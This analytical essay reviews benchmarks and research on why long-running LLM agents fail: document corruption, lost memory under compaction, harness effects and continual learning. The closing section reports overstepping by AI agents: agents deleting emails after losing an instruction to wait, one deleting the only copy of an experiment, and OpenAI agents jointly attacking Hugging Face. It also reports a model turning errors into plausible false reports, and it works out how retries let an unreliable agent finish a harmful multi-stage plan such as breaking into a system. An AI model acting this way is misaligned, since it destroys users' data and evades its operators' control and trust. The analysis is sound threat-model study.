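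*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports better evidence, from 19 models run on the same editing tasks. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from accounts to music notation and crystallography files. It needs no human labels because every edit can be undone. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category and is then told to merge them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger.

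Each pair of instructions makes one round trip, and ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. After each trip, a program specific to the type of document compares the result with the original and scores it from 0 to 100. In a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't.

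These are the scores for OpenAI's general models, which span less than two years.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | First measured below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 2 interactions |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 4 interactions |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 6 interactions |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 6 interactions |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 8 interactions |
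| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 10 interactions |

The final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5, so the newest model damaged far less of each document. Serious damage also came later, with GPT-5.4 making about twice as many edits as GPT-4.1, on average, before the score dropped below 80. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, was still at 80.9 after 20 interactions. These are averages, so they can't show whether a typical document decays gradually or loses a large piece at once. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, which suggests sudden losses are common.

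Progress was uneven, as it was in the Pokémon record. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3 all finished with scores between 48 and 50, and steady gains began only with GPT-5.1. Short tests would have missed some differences between models. GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 finished 16 points ahead.

Even the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost about a quarter of the score on average, which would be unacceptable for most real documents. Developers have since released stronger models, so the figure is only for models available in spring 2026.

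Damage to documents slowed as the edits continued, whereas success on HORIZON's longest tasks collapsed. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of the score on the first round trip. At that rate it would have finished at about 56, but it finished at 71.5. Perhaps the first edits destroyed the most fragile details and left material that the model could handle. Most documents also had fewer than ten different edits, so later trips repeated earlier ones, which may have limited further damage.

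DELEGATE-52 only partly simulates a long-running agent. Each instruction starts a new session with only the document carried over, so the model never has to compact its history or remember a plan. A corrupted document has much the same effect as a false note, because the next session receives it with no sign that anything has changed.

In the one harness that Laban and colleagues tried, giving four models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4 lost only about 3 points and relied on code more than the older models did. Laban and colleagues call the harness basic, and a better one might reverse the result, because the harness has mattered a lot elsewhere.

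The type of document also mattered a lot. In Python, 17 of the 19 models made the whole sequence of edits essentially without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this in only 11 of the 52 domains. So a model could be nearly perfect on one kind of file and unreliable on most others, with the same context window. One plausible explanation is that developers train models heavily on code and much less on crystallography files.

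### Surveys and daily use

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers from 2023 to 2026, covering 19 benchmarks. They ran no agents themselves, but grouped the errors that other researchers had reported into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and problems with the measurements themselves.

The synthesis found that failures increase more than proportionally with task length, and that good performance on parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole. It also found substantial progress on single tool calls, short web tasks and narrow coding tasks. This fits a pattern in which each generation of models starts failing later in a task, so short tasks become reliable first. But the synthesis can't distinguish failures that newer models have overcome from those that persist, because it groups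 problems found in 2023 models with those found in 2026.

Benchmarks also leave out the faults that build up in ordinary use. One personal-assistant system has run continuously since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, its developers analysed 22 incidents and found at least 28 silent failures, in which no usable error signal reached a person. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people caught about 70% of the silent failures by looking at its output. Some problems lasted 13 hours and others 60 days.

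Most of the causes the developers identified, such as platform quirks, wrong design assumptions and lost error messages, also occur in software without a language model. The exception was a chain in which the model turned a fault into a plausible report. For example, if a news feed returned an error, the model could write a fluent bulletin anyway. This is close to a hallucinated belief, except that the reader, not the model, acts on it.

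Twenty-two incidents across eight providers are too few to compare models. But the developers' review of 15 incidents suggests how engineers reduce such failures. Their automated checks would have prevented none in advance, but would have stopped 87% from happening again.

### How the categories line up

This table matches each scheme's categories to the five types. DELEGATE-52 is missing because it scores damage without classifying failures. "Partly" marks a category that also covers other failures.

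| Type | Wang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Albayaydh and colleagues | Personal-assistant system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual misperception | No match | Perception (partly; mostly misread text) | No match | No match | No match |
| Navigation failure | No match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Hallucinated belief | False assumption; history error accumulation (partly) | Reasoning (partly); false memory of a step | Monitoring (partly) | No match | Chained hallucination |
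| Plan abandonment | Planning error (partly) | Giving up early; declaring work done too soon; forgetting a sub-goal | Misjudged outcome (partly) | Planning (partly) | No match |
| Goal loss | Catastrophic forgetting; memory limitation (partly) | Drifting off task; ignoring or losing a constraint | Action and plan (partly) | Long tasks (partly); planning (partly) | No match |
| Fits none of the five | Environment; instruction; most planning errors | Most faulty actions; flawed strategy; tools and environment; most checking and output errors | Most wrong actions | Tool calls; coordination; safety; measurement | Platform quirks; design assumptions; lost errors; missed maintenance |

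The first two rows are nearly empty because these agents worked mainly with text. HORIZON's web agent received a text outline of each page, and its robot agent received the position of every object. The counts are therefore not evidence for or against the gains in reading screens and finding routes seen in the game runs.

The last row is the largest. The families in Rahman and colleagues' scheme that overlap with the five types account for only about 40% of the mistakes, even when all planning errors are included. The true overlap is smaller, because planning errors include flawed strategies. For example, an agent that tries to find the ledger by reading every book in the building has kept its goal and followed its plan, but the plan is bad. That failure is neither plan abandonment nor goal loss, so a fall in both would not show that agents had become better at choosing plans.

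## Are the remaining failures set by the architecture?

The design of current agents guarantees that they lose some of their history, but it doesn't determine how much they lose or how often the loss ruins a run. Newer models of the same basic design seem to lose less, and the same model can do far better in a harness that keeps more of its history. Frozen weights may set a firmer limit on how much an agent improves with practice, but that is separate from the five types of failure.

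### The argument from frozen weights

The case for a fixed limit runs as follows.

1. The model's weights stay frozen while the agent works, so nothing that happens during a run changes the model.
2. What leaves the context window survives only in notes and summaries.
3. Notes and summaries leave things out, and the model that writes them is the same one that makes the mistakes.
4. Failures of memory and belief will therefore persist, however capable the model becomes.

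This argument is about memory, so it applies to false beliefs that remain after the evidence against them is gone and to rules lost during compaction. It does not apply when a model misreads a screenshot that is still in its context.

Cost is one reason the weights stay frozen. Another is that fine-tuning, a lighter form of further training, tends to erode a model's general abilities when it is based on only a few recent interactions, according to *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026).

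One long-time viewer of the Claude stream compared Opus 4.5 to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories and relies on constant note-taking. The viewer had seen one wrong assumption in a note halt the model for days, and good notes bring its play close to a person's. The viewer expected future Claude models to share these limits unless someone finds a better way to give language models a memory. An online essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, similarly argues that the model itself "stays frozen" despite all the memory aids engineers have added.

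Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates while people are using it. According to the essay, updates to notes and tools have helped somewhat, but nothing has yet made agents as good at end-to-end research as capable people become after years of practice. This gap is telling because agents collectively gather research experience much faster than any person.

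Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares current models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He argues that a model could learn the most valuable things only in use, such as what an organisation really wants and which mistakes the model tends to make there. People compress such experience as they learn, which an ever-longer context doesn't do, and he thinks this compression helps them generalise.

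Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), finds it odd that the field needs the term "continual learning." "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Others expect the problem to be solved. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel also describes a view he opposes, that long contexts may make new weights unnecessary. On that view, if an employee takes six months to become useful, a model could keep those six months in its context.

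An agent that works from screenshots is still a long way from fitting six months of work into its context window. At one screenshot a minute, about 125 eight-hour working days produce 60,000 screenshots. Opus 4.7 uses 2,691 tokens for a full-size screenshot, so they would take about 161 million tokens, or 161 times a million-token window. A written record would be much shorter, but somebody would have to decide what goes into it, which is also the problem with notes.

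### How fast the past disappears

The argument's weak step is inferring from the omissions in an agent's notes that failures will persist however capable the model becomes. An omission does harm only if the agent later needs the missing information, and a model that is better at writing notes leaves out less of what the agent will need.

If an agent needs one fact throughout a run and each compaction keeps that fact with probability p, the chance that it survives k compactions is p^k.

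| Chance that one compaction keeps the fact | Chance that it survives 10 compactions | Compactions until survival is an even bet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | About 7 |
| 99% | 90% | About 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | About 693 |

The advocates are right that a long enough run will eventually lose the fact, because the chance of keeping it never reaches 100%. But each tenfold cut in the rate of loss makes the agent's memory last about ten times as long, and nothing in the architecture limits how far the rate can fall. Coding agents are still near the top of the table, or above it. In the real sessions that Salle and colleagues checked, the next summary kept 81% of users' instructions. At that rate, an instruction has about a 53% chance of surviving three compactions.

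Engineers can also keep some facts in the context without relying on the summary to preserve them. Chen's harness, for example, copied a rule back in after every compaction. This works for facts that someone can identify in advance as important.

In many harnesses, an agent's past survives only in its notes, but that isn't a property of language models. Anthropic keeps a complete log for its hosted agents, so an agent that came to doubt whether the archive door needed a red key could check why it had decided that it did. If the agent never thinks to check, the failure is one of judgement rather than lost information, and better models might plausibly make that failure less common.

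### Better notes from the same design

Anthropic ran three models on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, with the same set-up, in which compaction let each model summarise its own past and continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Opus 4.6 came out about three months after Opus 4.5 and failed half as often (16% against 32%). All three models had frozen weights and a limited context window.

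Anthropic attributes the rise to Claude getting better at choosing what to remember. That is probably part of it, but a model that searches the web better would score higher whatever memory it used. Anthropic doesn't give the Opus models' scores without compaction, so memory's share of the gain is unknown. The step from 43% to 68% is a poor measure of progress between generations because it compares Sonnet with Opus, a larger class of model. The step from 68% to 84% is a better measure.

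Sonnet 4.5 could also benefit from notes, despite its flat score. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related benchmark, giving it a folder for its own files raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

The notes from the Pokémon runs show in more detail what improved. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had 31 files, which it had used to transcribe what characters in the game said. In one file, it wrote that Caterpie and Weedle are both caterpillar Pokémon, that only Weedle has poison, and that this was crucial for future battles.

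By the same step, Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 files. It had noted that a Bellsprout should be knocked out quickly, before it can put the player's Pokémon to sleep, that the bag holds 20 items, and that each entry point to a maze of spinning tiles leads somewhere different. Both models depended on their own notes, but the later one chose far better what to write down.

Anthropic's post presents this as a case of improved memory, but one line in the newer notes suggests that better notes may not end the problem. It describes a basement wall as "CONFIRMED SOLID" along twenty squares and gives the step number, 14,557. The wall may well be solid. If it isn't, the word "confirmed" will keep the model away from the gap, as the note about worthless items kept Opus 4.5 away from the Silph Co. key. The step number is an improvement because an agent with a complete log could use it to check what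 it had tested.

### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning. Comparing these scores separates the effect of the model from the effect of its memory more cleanly. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", also compacts long conversations.

The weights were frozen both times, so frozen weights can't explain those 37 points. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

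With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that 96.7% is 34 points above the standard harness's score at maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there was presumably little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain must have come from a fuller record of the game. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but it doesn't describe how that harness handles memory.

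This result doesn't refute the idea that memory is the bottleneck, since the theory predicts that an agent with a poor memory will fail and an agent with a good one will succeed. It does show that engineers can improve an agent's memory a great deal without changing the model's weights. However, ARC-AGI-3's games are small enough for compaction to preserve nearly everything that matters, and a harness can't do the same for months of office work.

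Changing the model matters as well. OpenAI's earlier experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol makes a rough comparison possible.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra with the worse memory scored higher than Sol with the better one. The two rows use different games, but Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private set in the standard harness, so the public games were if anything easier for it. In this case the new model seems to have made more difference than the new harness.

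Sol's low score had also surprised OpenAI. The company said that, in other harnesses, the same model had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone and beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. Sol could therefore learn an unfamiliar game, despite its 7.8% score.

### Does practice help?

The essays on continual learning are mostly about gaining expertise rather than forgetting. An agent might keep every fact it needs and still be no better at its job after a year, because it has only gained a longer file. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an online discussion, applies this view to notes. One side suggests that a model can leave itself advice, such as where to look first the next time it meets a certain bug. The other side replies that this isn't "real" continual learning, and that a language model can in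 principle do anything through its context window only in the trivial sense that it could simulate any computer without understanding what the computer was doing.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues complained in *Continual Learning Bench* (June 2026) that no high-quality benchmark existed for this ability. Several appeared in the following months, and their results tend to support the advocates.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave five agents a stream of research tasks, with and without a state that persisted from one task to the next. On average, persistence helped all five make faster progress within a fixed budget, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. When the paper compared equal numbers of attempts and left out the time before that first solution, only the Claude Sonnet agent kept a clear advantage. When it also subtracted the quality of each run's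 first solution, no agent did. Persistence didn't consistently improve final results.

So the agents got a head start from their past work but didn't become better at searching. One hint that they may have improved is that the gains in searching were larger on later tasks in the synthetic part of the stream. Within the Claude and GPT families, the agents that did worse without persistence had more room to gain from it.

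Another experiment suggests that agents fail to learn partly because they write down the wrong things. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (Foma, 2026) describes Continual-ARC, in which small grid puzzles disappear for a while and return with new inputs, so an agent can reuse its old method but not its old answer. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one unit of a sixteen-unit budget, and an unsolved puzzle counts as using all sixteen.

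Three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model, saved almost nothing with the notes they chose to keep. One harness loaded its saved skills on at least 174 of 175 returns, so it was finding its notes, but the notes held general advice that didn't reduce how much of the budget was used. When the experimenters told the agents to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could have saved.

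The model's weights and context window were the same in both conditions, and one instruction made most of the difference, which is evidence against a limit fixed by the architecture. It is also evidence against relying on capability alone, because Luna evidently could write useful notes but didn't until asked. These puzzles suit the remedy unusually well, though, because a short program can capture the whole skill, and nobody can write one for a skill like judging when a customer is about to leave.

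### Training that starts afresh each time

A model might fail to write useful notes because nothing in its training rewarded them. According to *SkillRise* (2026), standard reinforcement learning for agents treats each task as an independent episode and discards the experience afterwards. A model trained this way is not rewarded for leaving a good note for the next task or penalized for leaving a mess.

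Romain Froger and colleagues tested this explanation in *No Reset*, which was under review when Voss (2026) described it in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two benchmarks, one of software tasks, into sequences in which the history, files and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on single tasks were less reliable on these sequences. Training agents on sequences improved their reliability and also helped on kinds of task that the training hadn't covered. Voss gives the direction of these results but not their size, so we can't tell from them how much of the problem resets explain.

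*CRONOS* (2026) reports a similar experiment with robots. It compared control models trained in short episodes with models trained on much longer stretches between resets, testing both on four tasks in a row. They did about equally well on the first task. On the second, for sequences seen in training, training on longer stretches raised one model's success rate from 26% to 40% and another's from 18% to 33%. By the fourth task, it had nearly doubled one model's rate and tripled the other's.

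The models had the same design, and the gap between them was absent on the first task and grew afterwards, as the training explanation predicts. The comparison with office agents is loose, because robot arms don't have to keep notes about customers. Still, this is a clear case of a failure that looks like an inability to keep going but depends on training. Research on language models is also turning to training. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for training them as "long-lifecycle agents" with reinforcement learning.

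Patel quotes Amodei as offering a related explanation for why models get worse in long contexts, which is that developers may train a model at a short context length and then serve it at a longer one. Patel takes this as a sign that skill on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. It could also mean the problem is fixable, since developers can train at longer lengths.

Patel's deeper objection is that most real work can't be replayed. A developer can have a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same programming task from identical starting points, then reinforce whatever worked. But nobody can rerun an election or the first year of a business a thousand times, and the result may take months to arrive. If he is right, training on sequences will fix agents' failures in software work much sooner than their failures in running a company.

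Carrying everything forward doesn't always help, either. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents analysing data over many turns took 4.3 fewer steps per turn in the late stages than at the start, relying more on what they had already built and checking less. Resetting the environment partway through helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well. Some of that pattern is probably chance, because *LongDS-Bench* grouped the tasks by their results without a reset, and on any second attempt the worst results tend to improve and the best tend to get worse.

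### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what they predict for the next model if engineers leave the harness alone.

| Explanation | The next model in the same harness | What would help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Makes about as many errors of memory and belief per run | Weights that change during the work |
| Training that resets | Improves on first tasks, much less on later ones in a session | Training on sequences |
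| Harness | Changes little | Keeping more reasoning and history |
| Plain capability | Improves at every length, though long runs still fail more | Nothing in particular |

The strict version of the architecture explanation has already failed this test. Successive models in the same harness improved on BrowseComp and ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's newer model lost fewer rules at each compaction than its older one. For the same reason, the harness can't explain all the failures, although it accounts for a large part of them in any one generation. Context anxiety also went away when a different model ran in the same harness.

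Separating capability from training is much harder. Laboratories change both with each release and seldom publish the details, so Astra may have become better at games in general, or OpenAI may have trained it to write compact notes. *When Memories Get Good*, an online essay, expects gains from both. It predicts that ordinary progress in using notes and long contexts will make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Measuring the gap in performance between an agent's first and tenth tasks in a session would separate the two explanations. If the gap closes only in models trained on sequences of tasks, the resets caused it.

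A weaker version of the architecture explanation still holds. Some loss is certain in a long enough run, and notes seem to preserve facts much better than skill. This is compatible with HORIZON's claim that stronger models alone won't remove the main failures of long tasks, if "remove" means reduce to zero. But it gives no reason to expect the failure rate to stay at its current level.

### From lasting failures to limited danger

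If the failures do last, the sceptic can reasonably infer that an agent which can't keep to a plan for a week won't carry out a harmful one over a month without help. But many dangerous plans don't require a single agent to follow one long plan alone.

If an agent completes each stage of a 20-stage plan 80% of the time, its chance of getting through all of them without a retry is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the agent, or a fresh copy of it, can try each stage up to three times, the chance of passing a stage rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. The chance of finishing the plan then rises to about 85%, even though each attempt is still 20% likely to fail.

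The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is visible, does no lasting damage and doesn't make the next one harder. Those assumptions suit breaking into a computer system better than a long deception, where one slip may alert the victim. So the sceptic has a point about plans that depend on secrecy and consistency over months. But if a plan can survive failures that get noticed, repeated attempts can make up for low reliability. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

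Despite their remaining failures, OpenAI agents sustained a joint attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident in a report cited in Envisioning's *Persistent agent*.

Some harm also requires no long plan. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space did so in a single step. Forgetting can make an agent more dangerous if it loses a restriction but remembers the task, as when agents deleted emails after a compaction had removed the instruction to wait.

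Letting an agent's weights change during use would bring its own risks. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single, static model. Frozen weights make an agent forgetful, but they also keep the deployed model the same as the one its developers tested. An agent that updates its weights during use may stop losing its place, but its pre-release tests will have measured a different model.
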